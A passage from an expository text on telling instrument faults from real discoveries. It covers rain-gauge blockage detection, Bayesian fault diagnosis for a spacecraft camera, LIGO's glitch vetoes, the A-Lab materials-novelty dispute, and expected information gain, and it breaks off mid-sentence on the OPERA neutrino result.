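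Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, tested seven ways of making the comparison. The data came from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya, with one year used to fit the models and the next to test them. Tematelewo simulated blockages by replacing some gauges' readings in the test year with zeros. In some trials the blocked gauges were scattered at random and failed on different days. In others they were neighbours that failed on the same day, as they might after a dust storm. Each result is an average over 20 sets of simulated faults.

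One of the seven methods counts a rain gauge as blocked only when it repeatedly reports zero on days when the median rainfall of its neighbours is above zero. If a common-mode fault has also blocked more than half of the neighbours, the median is zero, so the software records a dry day and misses the blockage.

Two other methods did much better. The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory, which runs the Kenyan stations, has used one since 2019. This method predicts each gauge's rainfall from up to five neighbours within 100 km. The other is Tematelewo's own and starts by giving every gauge full weight. It predicts each gauge from all the others, lowers the weight of any gauge whose reading is improbable, and repeats the predictions. In a blocked cluster, comparison with the healthy gauges outside first exposes the blocked ones at the border. Once those count for less, the gauges further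 in stand out too.

The table gives the average number of days from blockage to alarm. Each method had to miss no more than 5% of the blocked gauges and keep false alarms to 20% of the healthy ones. "None" means that no setting of the method met both limits.

| Blocked gauges | Five-neighbour model | Trust-weighting model |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 12 scattered | 23 | 44 |
| Oklahoma, 2 neighbours, inside the network | 50 | 71 |
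| Oklahoma, 5 neighbours, inside | 38 | 44 |
| Oklahoma, 8 neighbours, inside | none | 42 |
| Oklahoma, 8 neighbours, at the edge | none | 30 |
| Kenya, 15% of gauges, scattered | 38 | 39 |
| Kenya, 3 neighbours, inside | 63 | 75 |
| Kenya, 3 neighbours, at the edge | none | 74 |
| Kenya, 4 neighbours, at the edge | none | none |

The five-neighbour model took 23 days to find twelve scattered blockages in Oklahoma and 50 days to find two neighbouring ones. It failed for clusters of six or more, when all five of a gauge's neighbours could be blocked. The trust-weighting model was slower on small problems but kept working on large clusters. In Kenya, where stations are fewer and rain is more local, none of the seven methods could handle four blocked neighbours at the edge of the network, where healthy gauges are on only one side.

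The delays do not rise steadily with cluster size, probably because they depend on when it rained, so differences of a few days mean little. Tematelewo recommends running the methods together and raising an alarm if either the five-neighbour model finds a fault or a joint method finds a cluster.

A better remedy is to compare the gauges with rainfall estimates from Doppler radar, as the staff of the Oklahoma network do, because dust that blocks ten gauges does not affect the radar. Sub-Saharan Africa lacks weather radar, and the observatory's check against satellite data runs only once a quarter, so it can take 90 days to find a fault.

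### When every explanation is a fault

Tematelewo also gives a small example of how to diagnose several sensors at once. Of five gauges, 1 and 2 are blocked and report zero for five days, while 3, 4 and 5 report rain on four of those days. The method checks each gauge against its two nearest neighbours, and the failed checks give four conditions:

- Gauge 1 reports zero while gauge 3 reports rain, so at least one of them is faulty.
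- Gauge 2 reports zero while gauge 4 reports rain, so at least one of them is faulty.
- Gauge 4 reports rain while both its neighbours, 1 and 2, report zero. Either gauge 4 is faulty or gauges 1 and 2 both are.
- Gauge 5 reports rain while gauge 1 reports zero, so at least one of them is faulty.

The method then looks for the smallest set of faulty gauges that satisfies every condition. Two sets tie, gauges 1 and 2 or gauges 1 and 4. Choosing between them requires knowing how a blocked gauge behaves. A blocked gauge cannot report rain, and gauge 4 has, so the answer is gauges 1 and 2.

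Computer scientists call this approach consistency-based diagnosis. It requires only a description of how the system behaves when it works, so it can detect faults that nobody anticipated. But it treats every inconsistency as a fault in some component. If a freak storm drenched one gauge and left its neighbours dry, the method would attribute the mismatch to a broken gauge, because gauges are the only components it considers. In a rain network this error would only waste a technician's visit, but a survey vehicle using the same logic would dismiss the vent's heat as a thermometer fault.

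### Predicting what each fault would look like

The alternative is to describe each fault in advance and predict the readings it would produce. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, do this for the cameras and software that a robot uses to work out where it is. They rely on analytical redundancy rather than duplicate sensors, which can be costly.

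The test case is a simulated spacecraft photographing an asteroid modelled on Apophis. The software finds landmarks in each image and calculates the spacecraft's position from them. Comparing whole images with predicted images would be cumbersome, so the method reduces the software's output to six numbers called reliability tests. These include the number of landmarks found, the number that stay in the same place from one frame to the next, and the sharpness of the image.

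The method then estimates what the six numbers would be, given the spacecraft's position and motion, in four cases: a broken lens, a scene that moves too fast for the camera, lighting that hides much of the surface, and a healthy system. Han and colleagues simulated 30 randomly varied examples of each fault to find the range of results it produces. Lens damage raises the number of stationary points because the damaged pixels stay put while the scene moves. Bad lighting reduces the number of landmarks but leaves the motion measurements nearly normal. Fast motion both reduces the number of landmarks and disturbs the motion measurements.

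This is a fault-signature table that gives probabilities instead of "breaks" and "holds". The probabilities also change with the viewpoint. In simulation, the same fault gave different results from two positions, so a fixed threshold that works at one position can raise false alarms at another.

Each fault $i$ starts with a weight $w_i$, and the weights sum to 1. After the spacecraft makes a manoeuvre $u$ and gets new test results $r$, the method updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

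$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \; p(r \mid u, \text{fault } i)}{\sum_j w_j \; p(r \mid u, \text{fault } j)}$$

Suppose three faults start with equal weights, and the results are ten times more probable under lens damage than under either of the others. The weight for lens damage becomes 10/12, or 83%.

The rule uses only the ratios between the probabilities. If the results have a probability density of 0.1 under lens damage and 0.01 under each of the other two faults, lens damage gets 83%. If all three figures are a billion times smaller, it still gets 83%, although results that improbable suggest that none of the three faults is right. If the asteroid threw out a cloud of dust, which is not on the list, the method would probably detect a departure from normal, but it would then have to divide the probability among a broken lens, fast motion and bad lighting. A simple safeguard would be to check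 whether the most probable explanation makes the data reasonably probable in absolute terms.

In the simulations, every method, including a set of fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only a version that also turned the spacecraft to get a more informative view succeeded in every case. Han and colleagues assume only one fault occurs at a time, and did not test the method on a real robot.

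Their list also shows that what counts as a fault depends on the system's purpose. Bad lighting comes from the asteroid's surroundings, and nothing is wrong with the camera. A navigation system can still treat it as a fault, because the system only needs to determine whether its position estimate is reliable. A system built to study the asteroid would have to distinguish bad lighting from a broken lens.

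### LIGO's witness channels

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) looks for signals that are easy to confuse with disturbances in its own equipment. It has two detectors about 3,000 km apart, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each sends laser light along two arms 4 km long and measures tiny changes in the difference between their lengths. A gravitational wave, a ripple in space from an event such as the merger of two black holes, causes such a change, but an earthquake, an air conditioner or a faulty laser can too.

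*GSpyNetTree-O4* (Álvarez-López, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that gravitational-wave detectors recorded short bursts of noise, known as glitches, about once a minute in the first part of the 2023–2025 observing run. More than 30% of the candidates in the catalogue from that period occurred close to a glitch.

Each detector records about 200,000 auxiliary channels in addition to the main signal, monitoring the lasers, mirrors, control systems and surroundings. Some of these, called witness channels, respond to disturbances of the instrument but not to gravitational waves. If a microphone and the main signal jump at the same time, the cause was probably a noise in the building.

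*LIGO Detector Characterization* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff used witnesses to find faults in the later parts of the run. In September 2024 the Hanford detector began having glitches strong enough to stop it operating. Staff compared channels from different parts of the optical system and traced the glitches to the unit that produces the initial laser beam. They replaced it with a spare, which also glitched, though with a different pattern in the monitoring channels. A second spare ended the problem in November.

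In another case, magnetometers at Hanford helped trace noise at evenly spaced frequencies to video cameras near the laser. The noise disappeared when staff switched the cameras off. The Livingston detector, whose cameras stay off during observations, did not have it.

Witness channels are less useful for finding a cause when many of them change together. Livingston's sensitivity sometimes dipped and recovered about every 30 minutes, and temperature, humidity and electronic channels at the end of one arm varied in step with it. Regression picked out different channels on different days and could not identify the cause. A newer method tests which channels change before the main signal does. Its early results point to a heating switch in the air-handling system, but this is unconfirmed.

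### Why a witness must be safe

A witness channel can also cause a search to discard a real signal. The main and auxiliary channels belong to one machine, and nobody knows all the ways they affect each other. When a gravitational wave changes the light in the detector, the control system reacts, and some of that reaction may leak into an auxiliary channel. If a search uses that channel as a witness, the leaked disturbance will coincide with the wave, and the search will reject the wave as noise. LIGO scientists call such a channel unsafe.

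Scientists find unsafe channels by using a photon calibrator to create an artificial signal in the main channel, a short oscillation that swells and fades. They then look for a response in about 5,000 auxiliary channels, those that record more than 16 samples a second. Only channels that show no response count as safe and may help to veto a candidate. Glanzer and colleagues report that the team repeated the test routinely at both detectors during the second part of the run, from April 2024 to January 2025, and found no significant changes in which channels were safe.

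The survey vehicle could make the same mistake. Suppose its designers put an extra thermometer inside the electronics housing, so that the software can tell when the vehicle's own heat is affecting the outer thermometer. Water from a vent would warm the housing too. Both readings would rise, and the software would attribute the rise to the electronics and miss the vent. The designers could find this out before the dive by running warm water over the outside of the vehicle and watching the inner thermometer.

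Such a test covers only the signals engineers inject. A channel that ignores a brief, weak oscillation might respond to a stronger or longer one. The housing thermometer might pass a ten-second test and still warm up during ten minutes over a vent.

### How searches use the noise estimate

Nobody can watch thousands of auxiliary channels at once, so a program called iDQ combines them. It learns which channels tend to be active during glitches and continuously estimates whether one is happening. It also reports a false-alarm probability, the chance that a detector with no glitch would show auxiliary activity at least as significant as what was observed. A very small value is therefore strong evidence of a glitch. The calculation does not use the main signal's shape, so an unusual shape does not make the signal more likely to be classed as a glitch.

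The main user of iDQ is PyCBC, a program that compares the data with calculated waveforms, or templates, for pairs of merging black holes or neutron stars. PyCBC uses iDQ in two ways:

- **During observations**, when astronomers need an alert within minutes, it discards any candidate within one second of a moment when the false-alarm probability falls below 1 in 10,000.
- **In the later analysis**, it marks the quarter of a second on either side of each probable glitch. It does not discard the candidates there, but it lowers their ranking according to how often noise imitates that type of signal.

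Glanzer and colleagues report that in two weeks of Hanford data from mid-2025, the marked periods made up 0.08% of the observing time but contained nearly 14% of the detector's matches to the shortest templates, more than 100 times the usual rate. Short templates resemble glitches, so a short candidate in a marked period is ranked much lower. Longer templates matched at closer to their normal rate, so longer candidates are almost unaffected. Nearly a third of catalogued candidates are close to a glitch, so a rule that discarded every candidate near one would lose many real events.

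The other real-time merger searches receive iDQ's output but rely on their own methods to reject noise. People review the surviving candidates from every search and sometimes withdraw one.

A glitch and a gravitational wave can also occur together. An earlier version of GSpyNetTree, a program that classifies images of the data around each candidate, could give each image only one label: a type of glitch, a gravitational wave or nothing. In test images that contained both a wave and a glitch, it labelled more than 60% of the waves as glitches only. Álvarez-López and colleagues changed the program so that it can report both. In tests, the new version identified between 95.4% and 97.9% of glitches, depending on the mass range of the candidates, and correctly reported no glitch in 96.0% to 97.1% of the images without one. A misfit can likewise come from both the sensor and the world, as in the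 thermometer table, where the water is warm and C is stuck.

Álvarez-López and colleagues note that iDQ cannot detect glitches that leave no trace in the auxiliary channels. These include most "blips", a common type of glitch that lasts a fraction of a second. Hanford recorded 0.84 blips an hour in the last part of the run, or about 20 a day. If the auxiliary channels show no disturbance, that is therefore only weak evidence that a short signal came from space.

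### Signals of unknown shape

A merger has a predictable waveform, which helps separate it from noise. Scientists also look for bursts whose shape nobody can predict well, such as a signal from an exploding star. Burst searches have no template for rejecting a blip, so they depend more on comparing the detectors. A gust of wind at Hanford does not shake the Livingston detector, but a gravitational wave reaches both sites within 10 milliseconds of each other, because it travels at the speed of light and the sites are 3,000 km apart.

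Coincidence in time is not enough. If each detector has one glitch a minute, independently of the other, two glitches will fall within 10 milliseconds of each other by chance about once every two days:

$$\frac{1}{60\ \text{s}} \times \frac{1}{60\ \text{s}} \times 0.02\ \text{s} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{per second} \approx 0.5\ \text{per day}$$

Burst searches therefore also require the extra power to be coherent, meaning that the detectors must record matching signals, not just simultaneous ones. Many also discard periods when witness channels show serious problems. Glanzer and colleagues put the loss at about 0.1% of the data.

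Scientists can measure how often chance produces a match between two detectors by shifting one detector's data by several seconds and running the search again. A real wave can't reach the two sites several seconds apart, so every match in the shifted data is a coincidence. This works well for noise that is independent at each site, but it can miss a disturbance that reaches both at once.

Distant detectors can still have common-mode faults. Both LIGO detectors use American mains electricity, and their signals correlate near its frequency of 60 Hz. Schumann resonances, natural oscillations of the Earth's magnetic field that extend around the planet, could also affect both sites. These shared disturbances matter most to searches for a faint, continuous background of gravitational waves, because that background would also appear as a correlation between the detectors. The searches remove contaminated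 frequencies, and LIGO measures the magnetic field with two buried magnetometers at each site.

Those magnetometers themselves shared a calibration error. When staff recalibrated them in 2025, the calibration factors were about 20% lower at Hanford and 70–75% lower at Livingston than the values from 2018 and 2019. Glanzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier campaigns, in which staff had not fully isolated the reference magnetometer from the one they were calibrating. Comparing a site's two magnetometers with each other might not have exposed the error, because both had gone through the same procedure.

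### Ten thousand candidates and no coincidence

A search for anything unfamiliar produces far more candidates than a search for a known shape, so its checks need to be reliable. Cirfeta (2026), in *An Unsupervised Search for Novel Instrumental Glitches in LIGO O4a*, looked for new types of glitch in data from the first part of LIGO's fourth observing run. The software used a neural network's features to score each stretch of data by its distance from known noise, and flagged 10,372 distant candidates.

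The reference noise came from the previous observing run, and the detectors had changed since then. When Cirfeta compared the candidates with noise from their own run, only 28.3% still stood out. Of those, 99.77% fell into one cluster. This was not evidence of a single new phenomenon, because 3,000 ordinary stretches of noise, processed in the same way, also all fell into one cluster. The clustering reflected how the network arranges its data.

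Cirfeta then checked witness channels using coherence, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely two channels follow each other at a given frequency. The original rule attributed a candidate to a witness if their coherence reached 0.6. In theory, unrelated channels would reach that level in about one of every 100 million tests. Cirfeta measured the rate on time-shifted data, where any match is due to chance, and found 23%. The theoretical rate assumed nearly Gaussian noise, but real channels contain mains hum and other persistent tones that produce high coherence by chance.

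With ten independent witness channels and a 23% false-positive rate for each, 93% of real signals would match at least one channel by chance, and the search would dismiss them as instrumental. Cirfeta replaced the fixed threshold with one measured separately for each event. The new threshold is based on the highest coherence that any channel reaches in time-shifted data, so it accounts for the number of channels tested. With this threshold, one of two isolated candidates clearly matched a control channel, with a coherence of 0.987 against a threshold of 0.545, and the other matched none.

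The method for comparing detectors also had to be replaced. The first version compared the neural network's descriptions of the two signals and could not tell artificial coincident signals from unrelated noise. The new version compares the waveforms directly, allowing for the travel time between the sites. It gave a score of 1.00 for identical waveforms and 0.043 for independent noise. Cirfeta applied it to 8,749 of the candidates and found no coincident event.

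About 13 candidates (0.149%) passed the threshold, but its nominal 1% false-alarm rate would predict about 87. Such a large shortfall suggests that the candidates differed from the time-shifted data used to set the threshold, and that the test was stricter than the nominal rate implies. A real wave would also reach each detector mixed with different noise and would score below 1.00. Cirfeta did not test the search on realistic astrophysical signals, so the result is better evidence about glitches than about the absence of unknown waves.

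The paper classifies the isolated candidate that matched no witness as an uncatalogued instrumental outlier and reports no unexplained events. But no check had identified the part of the detector that produced the candidate.

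## The A-Lab dispute over whether a robotic laboratory made new materials

Software that picks an explanation from a fixed list is wrong whenever the true explanation is not on the list. Such a list was central to a dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in Nature, that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists argued that none of them was new. Nature published a correction in January 2026, and the title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel".

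### From a database to a powder

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures, many of which exist only as calculations. It chose compounds that were calculated to be stable, or nearly so, and that the database marked as "theoretical", meaning they were absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalogue of structures found by experiment. The team then excluded compounds containing rare, toxic or radioactive elements, compounds likely to react with air, and compositions that appeared in a handbook or in recipes mined from 24,000 papers. From the remaining 146 candidates, it chose those with readily available ingredients.

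For each target, machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. If the software estimated that the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise another algorithm used a record of reactions the lab had already observed to propose new recipes. A wrong identification could therefore end the search for a better recipe and add a false reaction to the record used to propose later recipes.

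### Reading a powder with X-rays

In a crystal, the same arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction, so the atoms lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $d$ is the distance between layers, and $\theta$ is the angle at which the rays strike them. The instrument plots the strength of the reflected X-rays against $2\theta$, the total angle through which the rays turn. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms the layers contain, because elements with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. In a mixture, the patterns of the components add together.

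Chemists use a method called Rietveld refinement to identify a powder. They assume a structure, compute its diffraction pattern, and adjust quantities such as the spacing of the atoms, the width of the peaks and the share of each component until the computed pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. If a large difference remains, the assumed structure is probably wrong.

The A-Lab automated this work. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target's computed structure and of known ICSD structures containing its elements. The software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the most common answer. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that answer. A second program then tried to confirm the answer by Rietveld refinement.

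### An ordered answer for a disordered powder

In an ordered crystal, each element has its own set of positions. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a crystal of mixed salts. Disorder is very common in inorganic solids, but the Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom in one place. The team also gave the A-Lab's software no earlier experimental reports of the targets, so the only entry on the list for each target was an ordered structure.

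One target was an ordered form of MgTi₂NiO₆. Chemists already knew a disordered form, in which magnesium and nickel share positions. Both forms produce peaks at the same angles and nearly the same heights. The network's training patterns included random changes in peak height, to imitate grains that lie in a preferred direction, so the network had probably learned to ignore such small differences. Even if the powder was the disordered form, its pattern would still have matched the ordered target very well.

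All 100 runs could agree on such an answer, so their agreement doesn't show that the list contains the right structure. The fault-diagnosis method for the asteroid camera has the same weakness, since it divides all the probability among known faults. So does software that converts satellite readings into ozone amounts by choosing among a limited set of ozone profiles. In each case, the software can miss the true answer because it isn't among the options, even when the instrument works and the physics is sound.

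### The critique, worked through for one compound

Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). The group included Robert Palgrave of University College London, who had raised the first objections on social media, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. Their clearest example is Mg₃NiO₄.

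Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, in which the metal atoms sit at the corners and face centres of a cube. In the predicted compound, nickel occupies the corners and magnesium occupies the face centres. In the disordered version, each of these sites has a three-quarters chance of holding magnesium and a one-quarter chance of holding nickel.

Consider the layers of atoms parallel to one face of the cube. There is one layer at the face and another halfway to the opposite face. At the angle where reflections from successive cubes reinforce one another, the reflection from the halfway layer is half a wavelength out of step and cancels them. In the disordered crystal the layers are alike on average, so the cancellation is complete and no peak appears. In the ordered crystal, layers that are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers of magnesium alone.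 Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so the cancellation is incomplete and a small peak remains. For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and a cube 4.203 Å wide, the peak is at

$$\sin\theta = \frac{1.54}{2 \times 4.203} = 0.183, \qquad 2\theta = 21.1^\circ$$

The A-Lab's pattern has no peak there. Leeman and colleagues also estimated the composition from the width of the cubic unit cell, which is 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide. The sample's width of 4.203 Å is about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The sample had the predicted composition but not the predicted arrangement of atoms. Chemists had studied disordered mixtures of these two oxides for years.

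People were partly responsible for this mistake. After the A-Lab's own attempts at Mg₃NiO₄ failed, staff made the sample by regrinding and reheating the powder by hand. The structure file they published for it described a disordered structure. Under the team's rules, when the automated fit was poor, people would try disordered versions of the target and still count a good match as a success. This widened the list of structures they considered, but they did not treat an existing report of the disordered version as a reason to withdraw the claim of novelty.

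### How far the critique reaches

The original article classed 36 products as full successes and seven as partial ones, including two that needed human help. Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of the 36, and a disordered version of each was already known. In 18 the fit was very poor, often missing intense peaks. In eight the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted, and three compounds were correctly identified but already reported. Some products had more than one of these problems. The closed list accounts for much of the missing order, but the poor fits show that the automated refinement was unreliable.

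For some targets, the existing X-ray scan could not have shown whether the atoms were ordered. In Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the order depends on which sites hold tin and which hold antimony, but X-rays barely distinguish these elements because they have 50 and 51 electrons. Leeman and colleagues could fit the pattern with tin oxide and a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order would have produced a new peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

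The critique has limits too. Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the data from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive. For many of the phosphates, they matched peaks to known compounds without a full refinement. They also said that other recipes might still produce the ordered compounds. Their analysis shows that known materials could explain nearly all the patterns, so the patterns were not evidence of new ones, but it doesn't prove that every sample lacked the predicted compound.

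A later study supports Leeman and colleagues on the main point. In *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that searches the ICSD for known disordered versions of a predicted structure. Ordering makes a crystal less symmetrical, so the program works backwards from the ordered structure to more symmetrical ones in which elements share positions. Together, the program and Leeman and colleagues' manual search found known disordered versions of 22 of 35 targets that the A-Lab reported making. The program found three that the manual search had missed.

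### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he offered new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. This evidence counters the suspicion that the recipes had failed altogether, but it cannot show whether the products' atoms were ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound have the same composition. Chemistry World (2024) quotes Ceder as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what a human could do outside it.

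The corrected article reports 36 successes from 57 targets. Szymanski and colleagues refitted the patterns by hand and found that, for each of the 36, the fit was satisfactory only if it included the target. They judged four other products inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone, because known compounds could produce similar patterns. The corrected article also removed one of the original 41 successes along with its target. Dairaghi, in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, puts the rate of misattribution at 12%, which matches five products out of 41. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the critique, which included the two made with human help and excluded products that were less than half target.

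In the correction, the team also explains what it meant by its claims. The targets were "new to the lab", meaning that they were missing from the data used to train the recipe software. The team acknowledges that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of the targets. It counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

Under those definitions, the two sides can agree about a powder and still disagree about whether it was a discovery. The refits support the claims that the A-Lab made materials with the targets' general structure and that published recipes can guide a robot to them, but not the claim that the materials were new. If the ordered and disordered versions count as the same material, then targets with a known disordered version were not new. If they count as different, the A-Lab had not shown that it made the predicted ordered version.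 Leeman and colleagues insist that they are different, because order affects properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction.

### Checks that would have caught the error

Some of the checks need no experiment. The program written by Yamazaki and colleagues could have flagged many of the targets before the robots began any synthesis. If a disordered version of a material is already known, the laboratory may still be able to make the ordered one, but it will need evidence of order.

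Models can also predict which compounds are likely to be disordered. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together, and fitted both ordered and disordered structural models to the results. Ten targets formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and a model that uses only the chemical formula had given nine of them a probability of disorder above 50%. Three compounds with no earlier report formed a predicted ordered structure, and the model had given them probabilities of 18% to 20%. However, many targets with low probabilities separated into other compounds.

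Di Gianluca and colleagues also found that the label "theoretical" in the Materials Project was not a reliable test of novelty. One of their targets, YSnCu, had that label although it was in the ICSD. The A-Lab had started from the same label when selecting its targets.

During the analysis, the software could have compared each target with its disordered version and with mixtures of known compounds. For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, a peak near 18.4° should be 59% as high as the strongest peak if magnesium and nickel are ordered, and 33% if they are not. The ordered model greatly overestimated this peak's height. When the ordered and disordered versions differ as little as they do for MgTi₂NiO₆, a good fit to one is not evidence against the other, and the laboratory needs a more precise scan or a different instrument.

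### What the laboratory changed

The group behind the A-Lab has since built new identification software, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025). The program searches through combinations of known structures, runs a Rietveld refinement on each promising combination, and reports every explanation that fits well. If a predicted structure and a known one fit equally well, it suggests another measurement, such as elemental analysis. It also lists any peaks that an explanation leaves unmatched.

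In one sample containing six elements, Dara found four explanations with nearly equal errors, between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main components but differed in the third, which accounted for a peak near 36.5°. A program that reported only the best fit would have left out the other three.

Fei and colleagues tested Dara on 20 products of reactions run in the A-Lab. Dara accounted for every peak in 15 of them, compared with 16 for a human expert and 7 for a widely used commercial program. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the human result was not independent of Dara's. By July 2025 Dara had processed 2,453 patterns from the group and its collaborators.

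Dara still needs a reference structure to identify a material. The ICSD has none for a family of disordered battery materials made of lithium, manganese, titanium and oxygen, so Dara cannot identify them. When a structure is missing, Dara usually returns no result or a visibly poor fit, which is easier to notice than a wrong identification reported with high confidence. In four of the 20 reaction products, both Dara and the expert left peaks unexplained, possibly because the samples contained structures that are not in any database. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes a program that proposes structures to explain such peaks without relying on a fixed training catalogue, then tests each one by refinement.

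## Choosing tests that separate a fault from a discovery

When two crystal structures fit an X-ray pattern equally well, Dara suggests a different kind of measurement, because both structures would usually fit a second scan too. The new measurement should be a discriminating experiment, one whose expected result differs between the rival explanations. A failed check rarely shows which part of a chain of models is wrong, so Cruz-Martinez and colleagues advise choosing comparisons that narrow down the possibilities.

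More data of the same kind reduce only random error. If the survey vehicle's thermometer reads 2.0 °C too high, the average of 10,000 readings will be 2.0 °C too high as well.

### Expected information gain

Statisticians can calculate in advance how much a test is likely to reveal. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Lindley showed in 1956 how to compare experiments using information theory when the only aim is to learn. The usual measure is now the expected information gain. *CO-BED* (2023) writes it in a form that suits the vehicle:

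$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid a)}\big[\,H[p(h)] - H[p(h \mid a, y)]\,\big], \qquad H[p] = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $y$ is its result and $h$ is the explanation. $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when one explanation is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. The formula averages the drop in entropy over all the results the action might produce.

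Suppose the misfit over the sea floor has lasted for hundreds of readings, which rules out chance. The three remaining explanations, with illustrative probabilities, are that the thermometer is biased (60%), there is a vent (30%), or the software has the wrong depth (10%). The entropy of this distribution is 1.30 bits. For each action, the table gives the probability of one result under each explanation.

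| Action and result | Biased thermometer | Vent | Wrong depth | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the same thermometer again: still high | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
| Read a second thermometer of another type: also high | 5% | 95% | 95% | 0.69 bits |
| Leave and return: the misfit disappears, then comes back | 5% | 80% | 5% | 0.43 bits |

Reading the same thermometer again was useful while chance was still a possible cause, but it can't distinguish between the three explanations because they all predict the same result.

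The second thermometer has a 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 41% chance of also reading high. If it does, the probabilities become 7% for a biased thermometer, 70% for a vent and 23% for a wrong depth, with an entropy of 1.13 bits. If it doesn't, the probability of a biased thermometer rises to 97%, and the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. The expected entropy after the test is therefore 0.61 bits, which gives an expected gain of 0.69 bits.

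A second thermometer calibrated in the same bath as the first might share its bias half the time. Changing 5% to 50% in the table cuts the expected information gain from 0.69 to 0.19 bits.

Leaving and returning distinguishes a fault from a vent because a bias or depth error moves with the vehicle, while a vent stays in place. The 80% is below 100% because the vehicle may miss the plume when it returns, and the 5% is above zero because a loose connection could happen to fail and recover at the right moments.

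The ranking also depends on what the mission needs to learn. If it needs to know only whether there is a vent, the second thermometer's expected gain falls to 0.42 bits, just below the 0.43 for leaving and returning, because its readings cannot distinguish a vent from a wrong depth. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) uses the term nuisance parameters for quantities a model needs but the experimenter does not want to learn about.

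Like any method that works from a fixed list of causes, the calculation can miss one that isn't listed, such as the vehicle's motors warming both thermometers. In that case, the software would still be 70% confident of a vent after a second high reading.

### The usual moves and what they rule out

Scientists rely on a few familiar tests, each of which rules out some causes and leaves others open. They seldom write down probabilities for every test.

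One test is to **measure a known reference**. The vehicle could carry a sealed cell of melting ice and check that the thermometer reads 0 °C in it. A correct reading rules out a constant bias at that temperature on that day, but not a fault that appears only under pressure or begins a month later. The check also tests only the measurement, so it would not have exposed the gaps in the A-Lab's list of structures.

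Swapping components can show which part is faulty. If one of two thermometers reads high and the high reading moves with the thermometer when their cables are swapped, the thermometer is at fault. If the high reading stays with the cable, the fault is in the cable or the electronics behind it. When the swap uses a spare, the spare must work. At LIGO's Hanford detector, the first spare laser unit also produced glitches. Unplugging a part can also fix a fault by accident before anyone has found it.

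A radio telescope can test whether a signal comes from a star by looking at the star, then at another part of the sky, then at the star again. A signal that appears only when the telescope points at the star is unlikely to come from the receiver or nearby equipment, unless the interference happens to switch on and off at the same times.

Engineers can inject a signal of known size and timing and check the output, as LIGO's staff do with their photon calibrator. This tests everything after the point of injection but nothing before it. It can also show whether the software would discard a real discovery, which a reference sample of something ordinary cannot.

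Repeating the measurement with an independent instrument rules out faults in the parts that the two instruments do not share. The test's value therefore depends on having a list of what they do share, including clocks, calibration and software.

### OPERA's early neutrinos

The OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos in a beam from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. Neutrinos are particles that pass easily through rock. Light would cover the distance in about 2.44 million nanoseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported, from 15,223 events, that the neutrinos arrived 57.8 ns earlier than light would have, which made them 24 parts per million faster. *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012) gives the result's significance as 6.2 standard deviations, above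 the usual threshold for a discovery.

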